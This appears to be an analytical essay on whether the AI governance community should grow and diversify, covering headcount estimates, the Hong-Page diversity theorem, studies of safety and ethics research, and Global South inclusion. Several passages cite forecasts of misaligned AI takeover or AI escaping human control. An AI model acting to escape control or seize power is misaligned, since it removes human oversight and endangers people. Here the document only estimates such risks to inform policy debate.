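# Growing and diversifying the AI governance community: what wider participation adds and what it costs

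## What the AI governance community is, and the argument for opening it

AI governance is the work of devising and studying norms, policies and institutions for the development and use of advanced AI. It covers both a treaty between states on training very large models and a company's internal rules for deciding whether to release one. The AI governance community is made up of the people and organisations who do this work, in research, policy or advocacy. It is young and still fairly small, and many of its early members came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

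Some members want the community to become much larger and more varied. Others fear that opening it quickly would lower the quality of its discussions, bring in more newcomers than there are people to train, and make it harder to agree on what to do first. They disagree about breadth, meaning how many people, and how many kinds of people, should take part. The usual way to change breadth is field-building, which covers the courses, fellowships, recruitment, events and grants that enlarge or improve a field, as distinct from its research or policy work.

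### Where the boundary runs

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford, defines AI governance as the practical problem of devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. EA Forum's *AI governance*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, describes it as a field of study that ranges from global coordination on regulation to incentives for companies to be more cautious in their research. Only GovAI's definition covers a civil servant who drafts an AI regulation but publishes nothing.

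The size of the community depends on which kinds of harm count, and neither definition settles that. The narrowest reading includes only people who worry about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. A wider reading adds AI ethics researchers, who study biased hiring tools, surveillance and misinformation in systems already in use. It could also include academic lawyers and social scientists who write about liability or competition in AI markets, though they may never have thought of themselves as members of any community. The policy staff of AI companies are an awkward case because they write some of the rules that matter most in practice but are paid by the firms those rules constrain.

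In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition of AI safety, a field that neighbours AI governance. Its technical side studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, and the field increasingly takes in governance proposals. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By that definition, work on algorithmic bias or privacy qualifies as clearly as work on rogue AI, although many safety researchers treat bias and privacy work as marginal. The definition matters because a field's boundary influences what its members read, whom they work with, which standards they apply to one another's research and whom politicians call as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that political conversations about AI safety should include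 people who study social harms as well as those who study catastrophic ones.

Their argument is about which concept of the field would be best, and it does not show that the two groups would work well together under a shared name. But it does change what opening the community could mean. On the wide boundary, the community is already larger and more varied than its core members suppose, and part of diversifying it would mean reading, funding and inviting people who have been at work for years. On the narrow boundary, somebody has to persuade those same people to change subject.

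### Counting the members

The counts people cite come from Stephen McAleese, who writes on the forums where much of this community talks. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that about 300 people worked in technical AI safety research and about 100 in non-technical work, which includes governance. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), his estimates were about 600 technical and about 500 non-technical. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or part-time work that adds up to it.

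For the later figures, he searched for organisations, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at the number of relevant staff. One version of his list has 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, and another has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The largest entries on the shorter list are the European AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission, with 50 FTEs, and GovAI, with 40. The list also includes a charitable funder, a support group for whistleblowers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which work largely on harms from AI already in use. So even this count, which people tend to cite as the size of the catastrophic-risk community, includes organisations on both sides of the boundary that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe.

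Some readers thought McAleese's counts were too high and others thought they were too low. A commenter on the 2022 count went through the organisations one at a time and arrived at about 55 non-technical researchers instead of 100. For example, McAleese had credited one Stanford and one Berkeley initiative with ten and five people, but the commenter believed neither had any full-time non-technical researchers. In 2025, a staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, also thought the count was too high. McAleese had assigned the institute 25 full-time equivalents, and the staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about the governance of very advanced AI.

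The case that the count is too low is about as good. McAleese looked mainly for organisations that focus on AI safety, so a law professor who works full-time on AI regulation at an ordinary university will not appear. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he said that he suspects academic work has grown faster than the new organisations and that the true total could be much higher. Another reader noticed that he keeps revising his figures for past years upwards, as if each year he finds people who were already in the field, and inferred that the count of technical researchers might be short by 50 to 100%. McAleese instead attributed the revisions to a wider list and a new model, which assumes that every organisation has been its present size since the year it was founded.

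That last assumption makes the growth figures less reliable than the totals. A rise from 100 to 500 people in three years means growth of about 70% a year, but the curve McAleese fits to his own data gives about 30%. At 30% a year, a field of 500 people in 2025 would have had roughly 230 in 2022, more than twice what he counted at the time. Much of the apparent growth therefore probably comes from a longer list. A cruder measure points to real growth. The number of researchers using the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, though anyone can add a tag, and a fashionable one attracts people who were already doing the work.

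Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for 2026. The closest estimate comes from Olson (2026), who wrote in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That rough estimate is based on staffing at AI companies and covers safety roles in general. The narrow governance community most likely numbers in the hundreds. There is no reliable figure for the wide one.

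### From an Oxford group to institutes and campaigns

GovAI started in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. A handful of researchers at Oxford were already working on the subject in 2017, including Carrick Flynn, who thought most of its questions were still too tangled to hand to newcomers. That year Miles Brundage wrote a guide to working in AI policy for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation later made long-term AI policy one of its "priority paths", the careers it considers most promising.

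Funding for AI governance grew faster than the number of people to spend it on. Luke Muehlhauser made grants in this area for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that he and his colleagues had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good opportunities. The first bottleneck he named was that there are "very few longtermism-sympathetic people in the world", and fewer still with the interests and skills for AI governance. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.) This shortage is partly a result of how he and his colleagues searched. A funder who looks first for people with a rare moral outlook, and only then for skill in policy, will find few candidates even if there are many able policy researchers. Muehlhauser had a reason to search this way, since he wanted to fund the work that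 helped most from a longtermist standpoint, and people who share that aim need less steering towards it.

In 2021 GovAI left the University of Oxford and became an independent non-profit. In its report on that year, GovAI announced $3.8 million in new funds and plans to expand its field-building, possibly through an annual conference and research prizes. GovAI's acting director also described how people who joined had retrained, moved across the world, abandoned projects or left better-paid careers. These demands favour people with savings, portable qualifications and great confidence in the cause, which helps explain how a field can be open to everyone in principle and still fill up with similar people.

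The mix of organisations changed after 2022. Of the 45 organisations on McAleese's shorter list, 20 are listed as founded in 2023 or later. They include government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and campaign groups, such as Pause AI and ControlAI, which address voters and legislators more than researchers. Fellowships now train people for governance work in cohorts. GovAI took on 11 new Research Scholars in the period covered by its latest annual report, GovAI (2026). It works on specific questions such as how an outside party might check whether a company complies with its own safety rules.

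### The proposal of November 2022

David Corfield launched What Future World? (2022), a blog and community project, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. He hoped it would enlarge the AI governance community "in size and diversity", and explained why in one of its first posts, "WFW?: Opportunity and Theory of Impact". Few people read the post, but it brings together an argument, summarized below, that usually appears in fragments.

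1. Advanced AI brings a substantial chance of catastrophe, or of a bad future that nobody can later reverse.
2. The community at work on the problem is far too small for it, and its members are too much alike.
3. A larger and more varied community would be more likely to succeed.
4. Opening the community has costs, but the gains outweigh them and good organisation can contain them.
5. So the community should open, and the way to attract people is a hopeful and detailed picture of the future, spread through popular media and fiction as well as research.

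Corfield relies on others' estimates of the danger, mainly that of the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. A reader who thinks the chance is much lower could accept the rest of the argument and still not want to spend much on it.

On size, he considers the community too small "by many orders of magnitude". Taken literally, this implies a very large community, since a hundred people increased by four orders of magnitude is a million. Estimates of how many people a problem needs depend on the comparison chosen. In an exchange under McAleese's 2025 count, one commenter compared the 1,100 people in AI safety with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in British green jobs. McAleese answered that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, but that Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone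 and a few thousand talented and focused people had been enough for other hard technical problems. The commenter replied that it would be much worse to undershoot than to overshoot. That may be right, but only if the extra people do no harm, which is the point in dispute.

The evidence that members of the community are alike is thin. Corfield drew on many interviews and the team pages of the few organisations that then existed, and he promised an eventual survey. His impression may well have been correct, but he does not say whether members resemble one another in background, training or moral outlook. His evidence for the value of diversity comes from an article that summarises research on companies, banks and academic co-authors.

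The argument also assumes that more people will make success more likely. Corfield takes the need for growth "as given", and asks to hear from anyone who believes that the number of brains on a problem has no relationship to the likelihood of solving it. Hardly anyone believes that, but a sceptic needs to claim only that beyond some rate of entry, each newcomer takes more time from experienced people than they give back, or that clear questions are scarcer than people to answer them. Either could be true even if numbers and success are related over the long run. The post doesn't argue against either claim, so it gives the least support to the premise it depends on most.

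Corfield argues that growth might help in several ways, including by improving public understanding. He cites a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who found that Americans knew little about AI. He reasons that a government trying to pass an urgent measure would fail if voters did not understand its purpose, as he thinks the pandemic showed. This part of his case is already dated because most people have now heard of AI, although that is far from understanding a proposal to regulate it. He also expects wider awareness to increase public funding and attract more foundations and wealthy donors.

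Growth would also bring in more minds, including first-rate researchers who had never considered the subject and people with a single idea they don't intend to pursue. Corfield imagines a mechanism for anybody to submit questions or solutions. He admits that nearly all of them would be "duplicative, redundant, or wrong", but with enough submissions, one might change the field. Somebody would have to recognise that one, and the amount of reading grows with the number of submissions.

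Legitimacy is the gain he argues for with most feeling. The public could come to see AI governance as "a group of white billionaires deciding the fate of humanity", and he predicted a serious backlash if awareness of the issue spread before the community and its funders had become more varied. People inside who did not feel represented would leave, or never join. This is the strongest part of the case, I would say to any reader who doubts the rest of it, 

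because it does not depend on newcomers solving anything. A rule that binds everyone is easier to defend when more than one sort of person has helped to write it.

Under the heading "Dilution of focus and norms", Corfield acknowledged that wider participation could lower the quality of discussion and collaboration and make it harder to set priorities and work together. Dilution here means that newcomers lower the average quality of discussion or the community's adherence to its norms. His remedy was for someone to organise ideas so that those with the greatest potential are prominent and easy to find. He thought this was arguably the most important role What Future World? could play.

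He lists other dangers too. Publicity might alert bad actors to the power of AI, though he suspects they already know and concedes that this is hard to check. Frightening material might leave people in despair, or a catchy but misleading analogy might take hold. He judges that the benefits of an inclusive approach "significantly outweigh" the drawbacks, but he does not estimate either. His judgement also depends on a sorting system that did not exist when he wrote.

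### What became of the project

Corfield was an entrepreneur and former McKinsey consultant in London who had spent years working on the future of work. He came to AI governance during a three-month sabbatical, and planned to spend 70% of his time on the project and support himself through executive coaching. He got hardly any response on the forum. Nobody commented on the launch announcement, and the comments still visible under the longer post are about the colour of its links and a stray piece of highlighted text. Corfield no longer lists What Future World? among his ventures on his later profile.

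Corfield later built the AI Governance Archive (TAIGA), a private platform where "qualified" researchers could share unpublished work, find collaborators and avoid duplicating each other's efforts. In *Site maintenance, grant writing, and leadership handover* (2024), he appealed for donations to keep it running. He reported that more than 120 people used it each month while it had funding, that he had been paying for it himself for over six months, and that it would close in January 2025 without $750 or a larger grant. It is unclear whether it survived. His next project, presented in *Introducing Original Position*, concerns charitable giving.

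This is weak evidence, since small projects often fail for lack of money and neither venture tested whether a large, open community would do better work. Still, it is telling that TAIGA tackled the coordination problems he had listed in 2022, such as duplicated work, by restricting who could enter.

### Growth, variety and two kinds of community

Corfield uses "growth" in his post to mean increases in both size and diversity, which obscures the choice between them. In a hypothetical community of 100 researchers, 80 studied philosophy or computer science at the same six universities. Hiring 400 more from the same departments would make the community five times as large without making it more varied. If 30 of the original members were instead replaced by labour lawyers, trade unionists and former regulators, the community would become more varied but stay the same size.

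Adding people requires more supervision, desks and salaries, while people with more varied backgrounds must explain more to one another before they can argue usefully, even in a group of ten. Extra people help with work that divides into separate pieces, and people with different training help when the group has been asking the wrong question. Evidence that varied teams write better papers is therefore not evidence that bigger teams do. Corfield uses a single word for both size and variety, which lets evidence for variety pass as evidence for size.

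He also treats researchers and advocates as one community, though they need breadth for different reasons. Research produces answers, and a few very good ones can be worth more than any number of passable ones. Numbers matter more directly in advocacy, which aims to produce political support, because ten thousand letters to a legislator count even if most of them make the same point. Public understanding and legitimacy mainly benefit advocacy, while diluted discussion mainly harms research. On McAleese's shorter list, organisations that he labels "advocacy" account for about 79 of the 489 FTEs, or one in six, so the part of the community with most to gain from numbers was among its smaller parts in 2025.

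Some members think this balance is wrong. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that most good safety practices have been known from the start, but that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them, so they must be enforced. It cites a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as it does today, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's guesses about situations nobody has observed, but if they are even roughly right, a great deal depends on public support, which a closed circle of researchers cannot supply.

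The research and campaigning communities share funders, forums and often staff, so a campaign that brings in thousands of supporters may also bring a few hundred new people to the places where researchers talk. The burden on research depends on how well those places can take in the people who want to contribute there without limiting the campaign's growth.

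## What diversity adds, and which kind

Corfield wanted the community to become more diverse but did not say how its members should differ, which they could do in at least four ways. Demographic diversity is difference in race, gender, age or class. Disciplinary diversity is difference in training, and therefore in methods and knowledge. Geographic diversity is difference in where people live and which governments and economies they know firsthand. Diversity of values or aims is difference in what people want. One person wants to prevent human extinction, another to end discriminatory hiring, and another to speed up economic growth.

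A community can have one kind of diversity without the others. A Nigerian woman and a Norwegian man who took the same doctorate at Berkeley and read the same forums may apply nearly identical knowledge and methods to a question about licensing AI models. Two brothers from Ohio may approach it very differently if one is a nuclear inspector and the other a contract lawyer. Difference in methods, knowledge and ways of approaching a problem is usually called cognitive diversity. Its most obvious source is disciplinary variety, and most of the theoretical case for varied groups is about this kind of diversity.

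### The Hong-Page theorem

The best-known argument for diversity comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They claimed that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. They argued that the best individuals in a large pool tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places, while someone on a random team can usually continue from where a colleague stopped.

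The theorem is about a finite set of possible solutions, each with a different value. A problem solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns one at least as good. Solvers work in relay, each starting from the solution that the last one reached. The theorem also assumes that:

- every solver, working alone, sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution;
- wherever the group stands, short of the best solution, at least one solver can improve on it;
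- one solver has the highest average result over all starting points;
- a second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first.

The table gives a made-up example. Ann, Ben and Cal improve draft regulations worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and each cell contains the value of the draft they end up with.

| Starting draft | Ann | Ben | Cal | Ann and Ben | Ann and Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
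| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

Ben is better than Cal on his own, but Ann gains nothing from working with Ben because he gets stuck on the same draft as she does. Cal is the weakest of the three, but he is the only one who can improve that draft. Difference alone isn't enough, however. Ben and Cal together average 3.25, which is worse than Ann alone, because neither can improve the worst draft.

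In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, attacked both the theorem and the way people use it. The proof needs unlimited copies of each solver, which she illustrates with a die that picks one of six solvers on each throw. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six, and that group will always find the best solution. But if the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty solvers are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one, who all get stuck in the same places. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with one of them, and she thinks it unsurprising that the full set wins. An employer cannot clone applicants, and ten people told to paint a house won't all paint the same wall. She also found that the theorem as first published was false, because it omitted the condition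 that no two solutions have the same value.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not need clones. It has 2,000 points with random values. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 20, jumps forward whenever a step leads to a point with a higher value, and stops when no step does. There are 6,840 such solvers, and ten chosen at random and working together beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test this, she assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than a typical random group.

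Thompson's test is weaker than it looks because it uses a poor measure of diversity. It compares two solvers position by position, so it rates 10-6-17 and 17-10-6 as completely different. Both were among the ten best solvers in her run, and they get stuck at the same points because they try the same three steps. Counting distinct step lengths is more informative. Her ten best solvers had 10 of the 20 possible lengths between them, and the random ten she printed had 19. On a random landscape, a whole team gets stuck at a point if it is higher than every point the team can reach from it. The chance of that is 1 in 11 with ten step lengths and 1 in 20 with nineteen, which gives about 182 such points for the best team and 100 for the random one. The random team had more step lengths to try, which is close to what Hong and Page said.

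But their result also depends on the landscape being random. When similar solutions have similar values, as they often do in practice, a team of the best performers tends to do better than a varied team, although a larger pool of methods can restore the varied team's advantage.

The replies to Thompson have not settled the matter. Daniel Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though he valued what she wrote about randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not a reliable guide to whether or when it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extended the attack to Hélène Landemore's argument for democracy. It remains possible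 for a weaker candidate to add more to a team than a stronger one, but the theorem does not show how often that happens.

Experiments and simulations suggest that the value of diversity depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier research which found that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group has to estimate a quantity, and that the reverse tends to hold for hard technical or mathematical problems. AI governance includes both kinds of task. A varied panel should help with forecasting when AI systems will be able to do a certain job, but a few excellent engineers may do better than a varied panel at designing a way to verify how many chips a data centre is running.

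### A newcomer with other methods and a newcomer with other aims

Suppose a research group wants to prevent an AI catastrophe and two people ask to join. Lena, a labour lawyer, shares the aim but has never worked on AI. She proposes to study how airlines protect employees who report faults. Omar, an economist, thinks the aim is a mistake and wants governments to get useful AI to poor countries sooner.

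Hong and Page's argument supports admitting Lena but not Omar, because every solver in their model ranks the solutions in the same order. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the case for a wider range of values. If a fourth person joined Ann, Ben and Cal and preferred the drafts in reverse order, then whenever the best draft reached him he would replace it with the worst, and the relay would never end.

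There is a separate reason to listen to Omar, which is that people who all accept a premise seldom test it. A post on the EA Forum, *intellectual diversity in ai safety*, complains that insiders treat outsiders as not worth talking to until they have absorbed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Its author worries that people with the same reading will make the same mistakes. The cost of shared mistakes can be large. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. If they learned to think from the same books and always miss the same flaws, all five will miss it 30% of the time. (The figures are only illustrative.)

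How useful Omar is depends on why he disagrees. He may agree that preventing extinction should come first but think extinction very unlikely. Then he and the group disagree about a fact, and his reasons are evidence. Or he may accept the group's estimate of the danger but care more about growth. No forecast will resolve that disagreement, so they can only bargain. The group might do well to pay him to criticise its drafts in either case, but to make him a colleague with a vote on the budget only if they disagree about facts.

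### What earnings and citations can show

Advocates of diversity often cite evidence that companies with more diverse leadership earn more and that papers by more diverse teams attract more citations. Even if both correlations are real, they can mislead in the same way.

In an imaginary group of 100 companies, 50 are large and have a profit margin of 12%, and 50 are small and have a margin of 6%. Board diversity has no effect on these margins. But 40 of the large companies have diverse boards, perhaps because they recruit internationally, and only 10 of the small ones do. The companies with diverse boards then have an average margin of 10.8%, and the others average 7.2%. A consultant could truthfully report that margins are 50% higher at companies with diverse boards. Comparing companies of the same size would make the gap disappear, but a researcher has to think of controlling for size,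 and then for industry, country and age. Profits can also lead to diversity, if profitable companies have the money to recruit more widely.

Citations have similar problems. Authors from four countries have more colleagues between them who might cite the paper, and a funder that supports international teams may choose the strongest ones. People who find it awkward to work together may do so only when the idea is good enough to justify the trouble. A better test would assign people to teams at random or follow the same people as they move between teams. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that empirical studies of group performance have found both positive and negative effects of diversity.

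Arguments for diversity also tend to cite evidence about one kind of diversity and draw conclusions about another. When Hong and Page's paper came out, the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that the work was not necessarily about differences of race, gender or age. Yet the University of Calgary's *Diverse and Inclusive Teams Outperform Homogeneous Teams* lists the paper first among its evidence, and Page, in *Making the Difference*, used the same logic of combined tools to defend what companies spend on diversity training. Inferring cognitive diversity from demographic diversity requires assuming that people with different lives know different things about the problem at hand. That is plausible for questions about policing or welfare, since some people have been policed or received welfare themselves, but much less so for chip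 design. Fairness is a reason for demographic diversity that doesn't depend on this assumption.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers work

AI researchers have begun to measure how varied their own field is. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conference venues. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged to be about safety or ethics. They labelled a paper "pure" if its keywords all came from safety or all came from ethics, and "mixed" if they came from both. They labelled authors the same way, based on their combined papers, then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together.

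Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning the share of links that join people from the same camp. The two camps are of similar size, so the figure would be about 50% if authors chose collaborators without regard to camp. The separation is real, but it probably covers fewer people than the figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their camp. If one ignores every link to a mixed author, these percentages yield exactly 83.1%. If that is how they did the calculation, the 83.1% describes only the half of the field that publishes on one side. Many mixed authors may not connect the two camps, though, since one keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author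 as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a handful of people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from how AI researchers write papers together and has little to do with safety and ethics. Their figures on reach are better evidence of a gap. Within five links, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

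They trace the gap to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers object that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. The first complaint depends partly on the facts, since it is much weaker if catastrophe is likely.

Many researchers are less attached to one camp than the network suggests. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those who work on governance or on AI's social effects. One interviewee said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and several said that finding the right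 people was more of an obstacle than disagreeing with them. The survey respondents were recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so they are probably friendlier to the other side than average.

Bo and colleagues also summarise Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who find four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want an inclusive field with spaces for productive exchange between the two sides. They ask for less than Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose proposal would merge the two sides under one definition, and would let each side keep its own methods.

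### Growth without variety

The safety literature has grown quickly, so it offers a test of whether growth brings variety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, covers 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers, and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025.

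Papers focused on race rose fourfold, from 17 to 69. That was slightly faster than the conferences grew, but safety papers increased 38-fold. Race-focused papers stayed at 5 to 7% of ethics research throughout. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

Part of this follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this and add checks that do not depend on the label. In one check, they looked at the words each abstract uses to describe racial harm and found safety vocabulary in only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers. Their definition of safety is also narrow. Only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had earlier labeled as safety met it. Much of the rest was work on the reliability or explanation of ordinary systems, so the growth Silva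 and Oduro report is in research on highly capable AI.

The most telling figure is the share of safety abstracts that mention any harm to people or social groups, which was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. If newcomers had brought different concerns, it should have changed more. They seem to have mostly worked on the existing questions. Silva and Oduro see a deeper cause in the safety movement's intellectual history, which they, like other critics, trace to eugenics. Their counts are compatible with that, but also with a more ordinary explanation. New researchers may stay with established topics because those topics already have the supervisors, benchmarks and receptive conferences they need.

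These studies measure what researchers write about and with whom, not who the researchers are. They also provide little direct evidence about AI governance, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about governance, policy or strategy. But the mechanism would work much the same way there, because governance fellowships assign newcomers to mentors with established agendas. Field-builders who want variety probably have to select for it.

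### For and against a separate ecosystem

Critics who call AI safety insular have in mind the same institutions that teach newcomers the existing questions. Silva and Oduro draw on a 2023 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe the people concerned with AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The study covers four places where that community forms and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject on a forum, take career advice from the same circle, and then publish research for the people who recruited them. None of this requires a university, and much of the money comes from a few donors with similar beliefs.

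Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues against this arrangement. Transformer is an AI news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which by the article's count has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article argues that when funders and researchers live in the same few cities, and sometimes in the same houses, they can mistake groupthink for truth. Its best example is from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. One can check whether a method already existed, but groupthink is harder to establish because people tend to see it in those they disagree with.

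Defenders of the separate ecosystem have good answers. When it began, most academics regarded the subject as very fringe, so there were few other places to do the work. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers in computer science also increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Working with people one already trusts is quicker than vetting strangers. A commenter on the forum post *the academic contribution to ai safety seems large* guessed that the effective altruist part of the field does about 70% of the valuable work, though someone inside that part would be likely to rate it highly.

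A reader of the Transformer article replied that the ecosystem is more open than the piece suggests. The reader said that Britain's AI Security Institute had organised a conference for academics and offered £15 million in grants, enough for only about half the projects it wanted to support. They also said that most participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences. These examples mostly concern technical research, and in them the community draws academics towards its own questions more than it takes up theirs.

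There is also a formal argument for some separation. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups of problem solvers who share what they find with their neighbours. Mixing people of different abilities worked best at every stage. With different knowledge, however, the network did best in the long run when people sat beside others who knew the same things, because this preserved variety in the network as a whole. If everyone talks to everyone, they soon all know the same things. (Philip Kitcher's and Kevin Zollman's models of how scientists divide their labour bear on the same question.)

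This is a good argument against merging safety and ethics into a single field with one reading list. But it calls for several clusters of comparable strength with enough contact to learn from one another, so it is a poor defence of the present ecosystem, where one well-funded cluster seems to set the terms for the others. An interviewee told Bo and colleagues that even at the conference meant to unite the field, "the safety groups have money and presence".

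### Including the Global South

Geographic variety is scarce too. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 91% of respondents were in North America or Europe, although researchers who can travel to an international conference are not a representative sample of the world. The fullest argument about geography concerns governments more than researchers. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for GovAI before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, Sumaya Nur Adan considers whether rich countries should invite poorer ones to early international talks on AI.

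She acknowledges the case for small meetings. A few similar countries can agree more quickly. Most of the risk comes from the handful of countries with leading AI companies, so agreement among them may be enough for now. Rules that begin in a small group can also spread, as the European Union's data protection law did.

Her main answer is that as AI development becomes cheaper and knowledge spreads, many more countries will have capabilities that only a handful have today. For some dangers, one absent country is enough to defeat an agreement. Her example is software for designing biological agents, which needs relatively little computing power. If a single government fails to stop its publication, everyone is exposed. She adds that countries excluded early may later refuse to join, or may join a rival coalition led by China. These countries also have expertise that rich countries lack, for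 example from labelling the data on which companies train AI systems. And the rules will affect their citizens, which she considers an ethical reason to give them a say.

The weakest part of Adan's argument is the historical evidence that early exclusion leads to later failure. Adan cites two treaties that rich countries negotiated largely among themselves, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. But France withdrew from negotiations on the first and the European Parliament rejected the second, so the resentment of excluded countries cannot fully explain either failure.

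The arguments for and against including more governments also apply to different agreements. A deal on how to inspect the largest training runs needs only the few states where those runs take place, and forty more delegations could delay it for years, whereas a rule against publishing dangerous biological software needs nearly every state. Forty governments that first see the text of such a rule when it is finished will be harder to persuade. Inviting governments would not in itself bring their researchers into the AI governance community, either, because a minister from Nairobi can attend a summit even if nobody in Nairobi is paid to study the subject.

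## Whether newcomers lower the quality of discussion

Newcomers can lower the quality of discussion in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. Corfield's list of the drawbacks of opening the community treats them as a single problem, dilution.

The simplest reason newcomers might lower the quality of discussion is that they know less on average. Someone who took up AI governance last month may propose an inspection scheme without knowing that a similar one has already failed, or reopen a question that others settled two years ago. The average quality of contributions then falls even if experienced members write as well as before.

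A community can also stop passing on its norms. Many of the norms that keep a research discussion useful are unwritten, such as saying how confident you are, separating forecasts from hopes, and admitting in public when you have lost an argument. Newcomers learn these norms by watching others and being corrected occasionally. If newcomers outnumber the people who could correct them, they copy one another, and later newcomers copy them.

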